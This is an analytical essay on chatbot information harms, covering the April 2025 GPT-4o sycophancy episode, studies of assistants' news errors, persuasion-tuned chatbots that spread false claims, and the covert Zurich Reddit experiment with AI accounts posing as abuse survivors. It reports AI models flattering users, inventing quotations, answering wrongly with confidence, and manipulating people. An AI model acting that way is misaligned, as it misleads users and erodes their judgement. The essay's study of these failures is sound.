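Many information harms occur when a chatbot gives a misleading answer even though its developer wanted it to be accurate and the user asked in good faith. The label "accident" covers both a one-time failure and an ongoing error rate that a company knows about and tolerates. Clear examples from 2025 are a ChatGPT update that flattered its users for a few days and the wrong answers that ChatGPT and its rivals give about the news every day.

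### The update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Users soon reported that it praised almost any idea they put to it. According to VentureBeat (2025), it also supported delusions and destructive plans. Flattery can be an information harm even when it contains no false statements, because someone who asks for an opinion on a bad business plan and gets praise becomes less able to judge the plan.

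OpenAI published two accounts of what happened. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short post from 29 April, attributed the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May and covered the training, the tests and the decision to release. Almost everything known about what the staff knew comes from these two posts, and OpenAI had an interest in describing the problem as an oversight.

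OpenAI trains an update like this one in two steps. It first tunes the model on examples of good responses. Then it has the model write its own responses, scores them with several "reward signals", and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The signals include correctness, safety, whether users like the response, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The relative weight of each signal affects which responses the model learns to give.

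The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

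An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, while users' ratings put the flattering answer three points ahead. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and users' ratings have 20%, the honest answer scores 0.2 points higher overall (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3). If the main signal's weight drops to 70%, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher, and the model would learn to favor flattery instead.

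The system prompt may also have contributed. Fortune (2025) reported that a well-known hacker claimed to have extracted the prompt from the flattering version, compared it with the one used after the rollback, and found changes that could have encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI attributed the behaviour to training, though its first fix was a new system prompt.

OpenAI ran its usual checks before the release, but none of them measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time and the Model Spec explicitly discouraged it. The model generally did well on automated tests of ability and behaviour. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. People also seemed to like the model in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results.

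The A/B test had another weakness, which OpenAI doesn't spell out but which follows from its description. The metrics included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had just added to the training, so the model passed a test that partly measured the approval it had learned to seek.

The remaining check was a group of experienced employees who talk to each new model and judge how it feels. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they worried more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The numbers were good, and OpenAI released the update despite these vague doubts because the users who had tried it liked it. It later described this as "the wrong call".

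OpenAI watched the reaction for two days. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving, and late that night staff changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday they started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

### Grading OpenAI's decisions

OpenAI made several decisions along the way, and they belong at different points on the fault ladder.

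| Decision | What OpenAI knew, by its own account | Degree of fault |
|---|---|---|
| Adding users' ratings to the training | Each change had looked beneficial by itself | Blameless accident, or ordinary carelessness |
| Having no launch test for sycophancy | Staff had discussed the risk, and the Model Spec discouraged the behaviour | Negligence, at least in the everyday sense |
| Releasing despite the testers' doubts | Something felt off, but nobody had identified it as sycophancy | Between negligence and recklessness |
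| Not announcing the update | It expected a subtle change | Ordinary carelessness |
| Serving the model until the rollback was complete | The behaviour was plain by then | Known side effect, with a good reason |

The lack of a sycophancy test is the most serious lapse. The company was already researching "mirroring" and emotional reliance, but it hadn't yet made that work part of its launch process. Recklessness would require someone to have considered the danger in this update and gone ahead anyway, and the posts don't show that. An email from an employee asking for a sycophancy test would change this assessment.

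The decision to release the update is harder to judge because the testers' warning was vague. Ignoring a warning about a particular danger is reckless if the danger is serious enough, but OpenAI ignored a warning that something was wrong without knowing what it was. OpenAI says the testers "were picking up on a blind spot" in its other measurements, but it recognised this only afterwards.

In the last row, the highest degree of fault goes with the most defensible decision. On Monday, OpenAI knew that some people would keep getting flattering answers for another day, so the harm was a known side effect. But a hasty switch could have caused new problems, and the changed system prompt had already removed much of the flattery. The ladder is based on what people knew and wanted, and someone can knowingly allow a harm for a good reason.

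The episode as a whole is an accident on all three questions, because nobody intended the harm, the model behaved in a way OpenAI didn't want, and OpenAI alone could have prevented it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune that OpenAI had released a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". In Google DeepMind's scheme, the flattery would count as misalignment because training caused it.

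The rollback didn't end sycophancy, however. OpenAI wrote that the update had made the model "noticeably more sycophantic", which implies that it was somewhat sycophantic before. The experiment on sycophancy that Shah and colleagues cite did not involve this update. OpenAI reversed a sudden increase in flattery but left the ordinary level, which "accident" describes much less well.

### How often assistants get the news wrong

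Wrong answers about the news do not come from a single update that can be rolled back. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, is one of the largest international studies of them. Twenty-two public service media organisations in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity. Audiences had really asked these questions, such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" The organisations collected the answers in late May and early June 2025.

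Journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of opinion from fact, and editorialising, which means adding a point of view that the cited source doesn't contain. They found a serious fault ("significant issue") in 45% of the answers and at least some fault in 81%. The most common serious faults were in sourcing, such as giving no source or citing one that didn't support the claim, and they affected 31% of answers. Serious inaccuracies affected 20%, and a serious lack of context affected 14%.

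Many of the errors came from old information. In May 2025, three of the assistants named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April. Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of his death. Other errors were inventions. In an answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity included two quotations that the BBC couldn't find anywhere and altered a third. When a Finnish journalist asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini said that none had been and that the user may have been thinking of a science fiction film. Two astronauts had spent nine months on the space station on a mission planned to last eight days.

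Results varied widely by question. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had a serious fault, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The journalists asked the assistants to use their own organisation's reporting where possible, which may have created more chances for sourcing errors. The raters worked for organisations with a stake in the result, since the EBU uses these figures to press for regulation.

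The assistants were improving, at least in English. In the BBC's part of the data, the share of answers with a serious fault fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% about six months later, even though the second round used free versions and the first had used some paid ones. The share with serious inaccuracies fell less, from 31% to 25%, and didn't fall at all for ChatGPT and Perplexity. The two rounds covered 362 and 237 answers and used slightly different methods.

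The closest replication comes from Poland, where Polskie Badania Czytelnictwa, a company that researches newspaper readership, put 60 queries each to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity (Markowska, 2026, *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*). It found a serious fault in 46% of the answers and serious inaccuracy in 19%.

| Assistant | Any serious fault (EBU and BBC, 2025) | Serious sourcing fault (EBU and BBC, 2025) | Any serious fault (Poland, presented January 2026) |
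|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 57% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | not tested |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 55% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 25% |

The overall figures match more closely than those for individual assistants. For instance, ChatGPT did much worse in Poland than in the international study. Some of that difference is probably chance, since each assistant got only 60 queries. The Polish questions also covered specialist and lifestyle subjects, on which the assistants did worst.

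In another 2026 test, the start-up Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions. According to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error. Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, so the figure depends on how reliable that model is.

*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British charity Full Fact, used fact-checkers to grade the answers and found milder results. Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, and none repeated the central falsehoods on sensitive subjects such as asylum, but a chatbot could be right one day and wrong the next. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the test, gives examples. On 15 September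 2026, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as British prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave asylum seekers' weekly allowance as £8.86, a rate that had changed in June 2025.

The error rate in these studies depends on the questions and on how strict the graders are, but the studies show that errors are frequent enough for the companies to expect them every day. More people are also being exposed to these errors. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, found in 2026 that 21% of UK adults had used AI to get news in the past month, according to Press Gazette's *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*.

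Most of these errors would probably count as mistakes in DeepMind's scheme, because the cause lies outside the model. In some, a search returned an old article, or a satirical radio programme that the model mistook for reporting. In other cases, the model had a correct page and still answered wrongly. Invented quotations are also hard to attribute to an outside cause. According to OpenAI research cited by the EBU and BBC, training and testing reward models for guessing when they should admit uncertainty. If that is why a model invents a quotation, the cause lies in its training, and DeepMind's definitions would class the quotation as misalignment.

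### Does "accident" excuse anyone?

The word "accident" is itself disputed. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, AI researcher David Krueger (2023) objected to dividing existential risk ("x-risk"), the possibility that AI could wipe out humanity, into accidents and misuse. He argued that "accident" suggests an unpredictable event when the danger was obvious and people didn't take it seriously enough, so the word absolves those who should have known better. "A known side-effect is not an accident", he wrote under the post. He also objected that "misuse" suggests a villain, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world and most people are just selfish enough to accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal gain. He thinks most existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change.

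Several researchers replied that people are blamed for accidents all the time. Steven Byrnes imagined a driver who closes his eyes for 20 seconds on a dare and accidentally drives into an IKEA. He added that the official commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant, assigned plenty of blame. John Wentworth said he associates the word "accident" with painfully obvious risks that nobody dealt with. Rohin Shah, later the first author of the DeepMind paper, gave the example of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which people call accidents and blame on Boeing. To him, "structural" sounds more like an excuse, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong.

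Krueger thought this was a good point, but worried that people who look only at the developer may conclude that developers just need to be more careful, and overlook the incentives that push them to be less careful. Byrnes accepted that some people hear "accident" as "nobody's fault", and agreed that accident and misuse are a poor pair of categories for existential risk. By the end, they disagreed mainly about the connotations of "accident". Another reader noted that road-safety specialists are abandoning the word because of those connotations.

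The GPT-4o update supports Shah and Byrnes. OpenAI described an unintended failure and accepted responsibility for it. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) compared the second post to a good post-mortem of a service outage, the sort of document engineers write about accidents. He had found the first post "relatively thin". It also referred to "unintended side effects", but it left out the testers' doubts and the missing test. Readers of the first post could easily have concluded that the failure simply happened, which is the impression Krueger warns about. The second post still described an accident, but it included who had known what before the release.

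Krueger has the stronger argument on news errors. Each wrong answer is individually an accident, since nobody at OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to name a dead pope as the current one. But the companies can expect such answers to keep coming, and the BBC had publicly told them so by February 2025. Byrnes proposed to use "accident" for every bad outcome that the designers never wanted, however reckless they were. That definition puts the update and the daily errors in the same category, which hides the difference between a failure that surprised its maker and one that the maker had planned for. The definition is good enough for Byrnes's purpose, which was to explain to newcomers that AI could do terrible things without anyone wanting it to.

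"Known side effect" describes the error rate better, but it doesn't settle whether the companies are wrong to accept it. Newspapers also know that they will print some errors. Much depends on what people would otherwise have read, and the EBU and BBC tested only assistants. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports a comparison by NewsGuard and NPR, the American public radio network, that used queries built from false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. Planted stories are only one kind of news question, but the result means that an assistant with a high error rate may still be better than the alternative.

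The companies have less excuse for how assistants present their errors. The four assistants refused to answer only 17 of the 3,113 questions in the full European study, or 0.5%, against 3% in the BBC's first round. Full Fact's head, Chris Morris, said that a chatbot's answers come in the same confident tone whether they are right, out of date or about something that hasn't happened yet. Just over a third of British adults say they completely trust AI to summarise information accurately. A company that can't yet remove an error can at least have the assistant state that a death toll is still changing or that its figures are a year old. The EBU and BBC toolkit for developers lists both sycophancy and over-confident tone among the faults of news answers, and both make an answer more agreeable to read than the evidence justifies.

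An accident and an accepted error rate also need different remedies. After a one-off failure, a developer can restore the earlier version and repair the process that let the fault through. OpenAI promised tests for sycophancy, a trial phase with volunteers, and a rule that bad behaviour can block a launch even when the numbers look good. With a steady error rate, someone has to decide how much error is tolerable, and on which subjects. Outsiders can check that decision only if somebody measures the rate regularly. The EBU and BBC therefore want developers to publish their own results by language and market. The EBU was also looking for ways to continue its research on a rolling basis, but Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows that it was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026.

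### How much competition explains

If competition produced these harms, they would be at least partly structural, because a more careful company would lose users to a less careful one. OpenAI mentions no competitor in either of its posts. It says it released the update because test users liked it, and a firm with no rivals would also want to please its users. Competition may have made users' approval more valuable to OpenAI, but there is no direct evidence that it hurried this release. Even if it did, OpenAI could still have tested for a fault that its staff had already discussed.

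The case for competition as a cause is stronger with news errors. Renata Krzewska, who heads the Polish research company, says that technology firms tolerate wrong answers because users would go elsewhere if a model said "I don't know" too often. She offers no evidence, and she speaks for an industry that competes with chatbots. But users have other assistants to turn to. According to Digiday's *Comscore data shows how AI discovery is splintering beyond ChatGPT* (2026), ChatGPT's share of prompts typed into AI assistants fell from 70% to 50% between January and June 2026, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%. Overall use and ChatGPT's own audience were both growing, however, so these figures don't show that people left ChatGPT, let alone that they would leave a more cautious assistant.

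The explanation from OpenAI's researchers is structural in another way. If the tests the industry uses to compare models give no credit for admitting uncertainty, a developer whose model admits it will score worse than one whose model guesses. The researchers propose changing the scoring, which requires many organisations to act together. Web search has also made refusals rarer. NewsGuard found that chatbots' non-response rate on news topics fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero a year later, and attributed this to their adoption of live search. So at least part of the fall came from a new ability to find answers, whatever role commercial pressure played.

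Comparing the assistants gives some idea of how much shared incentives can explain. In the European study, all four had similar accuracy, with serious faults in 18% to 22% of answers, as one would expect if the faults had a common cause in the technology or the market. But Gemini's rate of serious sourcing faults was three times ChatGPT's and nearly five times that of Copilot and Perplexity, although all four were competing for the same users. Shah's worry about the word "structural" applies here, because it would let Google blame the market for a fault that its rivals had largely avoided.

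## Chatbots tuned to persuade

A campaign that tunes a chatbot to change minds intends to influence the people who talk to it, whereas OpenAI did not want ChatGPT to flatter people and the companies behind the news assistants do not want wrong answers. Even when the tuning succeeds, the chatbot can keep making false claims that the campaign never asked for. Because the persuasion is deliberate and the falsehoods are a by-product, the same conversation can look like misuse or like an accident.

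### Three ways to tune a chatbot

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on how chatbots persuade people. It covers three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation of two to ten turns with a language model, which had been told to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing final ratings with those of a control group who had no persuasive conversation. When the only instruction on how to persuade was "Be as persuasive as you can", the models moved opinion by 8.34 points, so a group that would have averaged 50 ended up at about 58.

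The simplest way to make a chatbot more persuasive is to put a strategy in the prompt. Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight prompts, including storytelling, moral reframing (putting the case in terms of the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (drawing out the other person's experiences). The best one told the model to present plenty of high-quality facts and evidence. It moved opinion by 10.60 points, 27% more than a basic instruction to be persuasive. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction.

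They also tried two kinds of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model trains further on examples to imitate, in this case about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added only 0.26 points, which could be chance.

The other kind used a reward model, a second model that scores replies. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations with known outcomes to predict, given the conversation so far, how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the person saw only the one with the highest predicted shift. The reward model's score did not depend on whether the reply was true.

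The reward model added 2.32 points to the open-weight Llama models. It raised a small Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.63 points on average, perhaps because their drafts were similar and the reward model had less to choose from. The researchers estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add about 1.6 points. Giving the model personal information about the participant added 0.43 points.

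| What changed | Persuasion, in points | Share of claims that were accurate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt to argue with facts and evidence | +2.3 on average | −10 to −16 in the most persuasive models |
| Fine-tuning Llama on persuasive conversations | +0.3, possibly chance | +4.9 |
| Adding the reward model to Llama | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| OpenAI's own changes to GPT-4o, August 2024 to March 2025 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
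| Telling Llama to use invented information | −0.7, possibly chance | −2.5 |

OpenAI's own changes to GPT-4o had the largest effect on persuasion. OpenAI doesn't disclose how it post-trains its models, and nothing in the study suggests that it was trying to make GPT-4o more persuasive. A developer can evidently make a model more persuasive and less accurate while making ordinary improvements.

### Why the falsehoods come too

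An AI system with web search graded 466,769 of the chatbots' claims and rated 81% of them accurate. On a sample, its grades agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But the chatbots tended to be less accurate where they were more persuasive. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when prompted to argue with facts, compared with 78% with other prompts.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated what a chatbot would do if a deployer combined all the most persuasive settings. It would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. It would make 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, which is between six and seven inaccurate claims. The average chatbot in the study made 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, which is about one.

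Inaccuracy itself doesn't seem to make a chatbot more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it produced more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, the number of false claims made no detectable difference once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The total did predict persuasion, with each extra claim associated with an increase of about 0.3 points. A likely explanation for the errors, which the study doesn't test, is that a model has a limited number of well-documented facts on a narrow question, such as a particular housing policy, and fills the remaining space with guesses.

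If persuasion depends on the quantity of claims, a chatbot may lose little of it by being accurate. At 0.3 points per claim, removing the six or seven false claims from the most persuasive chatbot without replacing them would lower its score by about 2 of its 15.9 points. This is a rough calculation from a correlation, and catching the false claims would also cost money. But fine-tuning made the Llama models more accurate with no loss of persuasion, so tuning doesn't have to make a chatbot less truthful. A deployer that accepts the false claims mostly avoids the work of checking them.

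### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

Persuasive chatbots are a new problem only if they can do more than existing persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, that tested leading AI models against people, including 56 competitive debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000. The models still moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers.

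The researchers then let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims per conversation, down from 37, and did no better than the coached debaters.

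The AI was also more effective at raising donations. In the last experiment, each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while talking to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years raised it by about 7 pence.

Two other findings matter for deciding who should be held responsible for the falsehoods. Participants could hardly tell when their partner was making inaccurate claims. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05), and people felt they had learned something just as often from false claims as from true ones. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend less on audiences than on the people who build and deploy the systems. Accuracy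 also varied a great deal between models. Some were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so a deployer's choice of model matters as well as its prompt.

However, when the researchers asked participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect and any effect on donations were no longer detectable. In the earlier study, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. All these participants were paid to chat, typically for 14 minutes in the later experiments, and few voters would give a campaign's chatbot that much attention. Because the effect fades, a campaign would also need to come back shortly before polling day or talk to people repeatedly, which nobody has yet tested.

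### The experiment on Reddit

To study AI persuasion outside paid surveys, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI-powered accounts on r/ChangeMyView between November 2024 and March 2025. People on this Reddit forum, which has almost four million users, post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users award a "delta" to a commenter who changes their mind. The users didn't know they were in an experiment or that software was writing to them.

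The researchers describe their method in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). For some posts, one model read the author's last 100 posts and comments and inferred their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. Several models then drafted 16 replies, another model judged the replies in a knockout tournament, and an account published the winner after a delay, usually about 15 minutes. This is close to the reward-model method, except that the judge was a general-purpose model with no training on which replies had worked.

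Replies that used the inferred personal details earned a delta 18% of the time, replies written without them 17%, and replies from a model that the researchers had fine-tuned on past successful comments 9%. Other users' comments earned one about 3% of the time. As in the British experiments, personal information added very little and imitating successful examples didn't help. The comparison with other users is rough because the 3% covers everyone who comments on the forum, including people who put in little effort, and because the researchers had to drop more than half of the 1,061 posts they had answered after somebody deleted them. The abstract gives no figures on accuracy.

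Besides hiding their use of AI, the accounts posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. The forum bans undisclosed AI content, and its moderators said they would have refused permission if asked. Reddit announced formal legal demands against the team. The university stood by its ethics committee's approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers dropped the study after the backlash, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

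The false identities are a different kind of falsehood from the errors in the British experiments. According to the abstract, a researcher reviewed every comment to keep out anything harmful or unethical. If so, someone on the team read the invented life stories and let them through, so they were a deliberate choice rather than a by-product.

### Four deployers and one model

Suppose four organisations use the same chatbot, tuned to be as persuasive as possible, which makes 22 claims per conversation, six or seven of them false. A political campaign wants votes and does not care about truth. A shop wants to sell coats. A health service wants people to stop believing a conspiracy theory about a vaccine. A research team wants to measure how well the chatbot works and does not ask for anyone's consent. The transcripts could look much alike, so the cases have to be distinguished by facts about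 the deployers.

| Deployer | Did anyone intend the harm? | Did the system behave as intended? | Could one actor have prevented most of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign | Not as a goal, but it accepted the falsehoods | Yes for the votes; it had no wish either way about truth | Yes, unless rivals are doing the same |
| Shop | Not if it believed the claims | Only partly: it sold coats but misdescribed them | Yes |
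| Health service | No | No: it wanted accurate persuasion | Yes |
| Research team | It meant to deceive, though not to injure | Yes | Yes, and so could its ethics committee |

How to classify the campaign's conduct depends almost entirely on what its staff knew. If the campaign holds 10,000 conversations, it will send out about 65,000 false claims. Staff who have seen the accuracy figures can be practically certain of this, which makes the falsehoods a known side effect. If they suspected a problem and chose not to look, recklessness is the better description. Neither case is intent in the strict sense, because the staff would have been just as happy to win with true claims.

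Whether that counts as misuse depends on the definition. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's covers any unethical use, so it includes the campaign. Anderljung and Hazell's requires someone to use AI to achieve harmful outcomes, and the campaign would say it was trying to win an election. Shah and colleagues' scheme is also difficult to apply, because it depends on whether the harm went against the developer's intent, and a campaign that tunes its own chatbot is partly the developer. If the campaign doesn't care whether the chatbot's claims are true, a false claim doesn't go against its intent. The developer of the underlying model may well care, but it may never learn about the conversations if the campaign downloaded an open-weight model.

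Of all the deployers, the campaign can also most plausibly blame structural pressure. If a rival's chatbot is moving voters with a flood of claims, a party that checks every fact may feel it is losing ground, and banning one party's chatbot would then barely change what voters hear. But the calculation above suggests that accuracy reduces the persuasive effect only slightly, so the pressure to tolerate falsehoods is weaker than the pressure to use a chatbot at all.

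Unlike the campaign, the shop knows its own goods, so it can check a claim that a coat is waterproof against the manufacturer's data before the chatbot makes it. A wrong answer is therefore an accident at first, but hard to excuse once customers start returning coats. Customers find out that a coat leaks when it rains and can ask for their money back, whereas a voter who has heard a false figure about immigration may never find out. If the shop restricts the chatbot to accurate claims and customers know that they are talking to a sales assistant, there may be no information harm, however good the chatbot is at selling.

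The health service's chatbot is hard to classify because it argues for a true conclusion. Hackenburg and colleagues cite one study in which AI conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories and another in which they increased it. A patient who gives up the theory because of six invented statistics has a more accurate belief about the vaccine but less accurate beliefs about whatever the statistics described. She may also discover that one of them was false and conclude that the theory was right about the health service. If the service tested the chatbot and missed the problem, this is an accident. If it found the errors and carried on because vaccination saves lives, it accepted a known side effect for a good reason, as OpenAI did during its rollback. That reason is a weaker justification here because the service could take the chatbot offline and correct it.

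Consent matters most in judging the research team's conduct. The British participants also met chatbots that told them untrue things, and in the 2026 experiments the researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was a person or a machine, but they had agreed to take part in a study. The Reddit users had agreed to argue with other people on a forum that bans undisclosed AI. On the broad definition, the Zurich experiment was misuse because it was unethical, and it would have been misuse even if every claim had been true. On a definition that requires an intention to harm, it wasn't misuse. The Zurich researchers warn in their abstract that "malicious actors" could misuse AI persuasion to sway public opinion, and a definition built around such people excludes a university with ethics approval.

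### When following instructions is the danger

All four deployers depend on the model doing what they ask. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that the methods that make models do this can also make misuse easier. They call an AI system aligned, roughly, if it tries to do what its designers or users want. Companies pursue alignment to keep a system from acting against its makers' wishes, but a person with bad aims also needs a system that carries out a plan reliably.

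One of their examples is learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to steer training, as in the GPT-4o update. The procedure works whatever the raters prefer. If the question changes from "Which answer is better?" to "How far did this person's opinion move?", the result is very like the persuasion tuning in the British experiments. Another example is representation engineering, which changes a model's internal activity directly. Researchers can use it to make a model more honest or less honest. The developers of constitutional AI, a method in which an AI system supplies the feedback, conceded that it also makes "pernicious systems" easier to train.

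Who can exploit this depends on access to the model. Anyone who can chat with a model can try to talk it out of its restrictions. Retraining it requires at least a fine-tuning service, such as the OpenAI service the British researchers used to build their reward model. Representation engineering requires the model's internals, which normally only the developer has, unless it publishes the weights. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore treat a system's designers as possible misusers too, including those acting under pressure from a government or an employer.

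Their argument concerns hypothetical future systems that outperform people at almost every intellectual task, and catastrophes such as a seizure of power. They say only that the same trade-off might exist in a milder form for today's systems, and they deny that it is inevitable. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is part of alignment. Research on robustness, which aims to keep models stable when users try to subvert them, does not lead to misuse as directly. Governance measures such as independent risk assessments would probably reduce both dangers.

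The persuasion experiments support part of this. Telling models to argue with facts increased persuasion most in those that were already the most persuasive, so a campaign gets more out of a simple instruction when it has a more capable model. But the health service also needs a model that follows instructions, because its remedy is to tell the chatbot to use only checked facts. Better control therefore reduces accidents for deployers who care about accuracy, but it also gives more power to those who don't. Whether a developer has made misuse easier on balance depends largely on whose instructions the model puts first. If a model follows its developer's ban on political campaigning whatever a campaign asks, it is well aligned and of little use to the campaign.

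### How companies and the EU classify persuasion

AI companies' safety rules differ in how they treat persuasion. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out how the company handles its models' most dangerous capabilities. The first version tracked persuasion as a risk, and its highest level, "Critical", applied to a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. Version 2, from April 2025, no longer lists persuasion, either among the risks it tracks (biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement) or among its five further areas for research.

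OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate in its effects or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's explanation that persuasion does not fit these criteria and that the framework is only one part of its safety work. Unconvinced, thezvi asked o3, one of OpenAI's own models, to assess the argument and got back a recommendation to restore persuasion at least as an area for research.

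The experiments partly support OpenAI. Persuasion is measurable, but its effects build up over many conversations and most fade within months, so the harm is hard to call immediate or impossible to remedy. Elections are an exception, because a false belief only has to last until people vote. The more basic obstacle is that OpenAI measures severity in deaths and financial losses, so damage to what people believe can qualify only if it leads to one or the other.

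Under the framework, OpenAI must test a model for tracked risks and put safeguards in place before releasing it. With persuasion left out, the main defence is to catch users after release, as OpenAI did with the marketing firm in the Philippines. This approach holds users responsible and requires less of the developer. Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe told Fortune that OpenAI may now be treating persuasion as a wider matter for society and regulators, which is close to calling it a structural risk. OpenAI was still applying the framework in August 2026, when it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) that its Astra model might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

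In September 2025, five months after OpenAI's change, Google DeepMind (2025) did the opposite and added "harmful manipulation" to its own rules for severe risks. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the definition covers models with strong manipulative capabilities that somebody could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially and systematically in high-stakes settings. The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) puts this risk in its chapter on misuse, alongside weapons and cyberattacks, and describes misuse as "threat actors" using a model's critical capabilities to cause harm.

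That makes Google responsible for testing and safeguarding its models, and the threat actor the culprit. This division fits a covert influence operation and could fit the campaign. But neither the shop nor the health service that spreads false statistics by mistake is a threat actor. The rule also largely excludes Google's own conduct. For misuse risks, the framework requires safeguards against harmful use only when Google releases a model externally, so the requirement would not apply if Google used a persuasive model internally for its own ends.

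Google's framework classifies manipulation as misuse, but parts of the company's approach also concern accident and structural risk. Google DeepMind (2026) describes its manipulation threshold as exploratory, and the company tests both how readily and how well models manipulate people. Participants talk to a model under explicit or non-explicit steering, and a comparison group gets no AI. A model that manipulates people without explicit instructions would be closer to an accident than to misuse. The framework also allows Google to judge the added risk of a release as low if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. Google acknowledges that some safeguards protect society only if all the relevant companies adopt them. Both points are structural because they depend on what other companies do.

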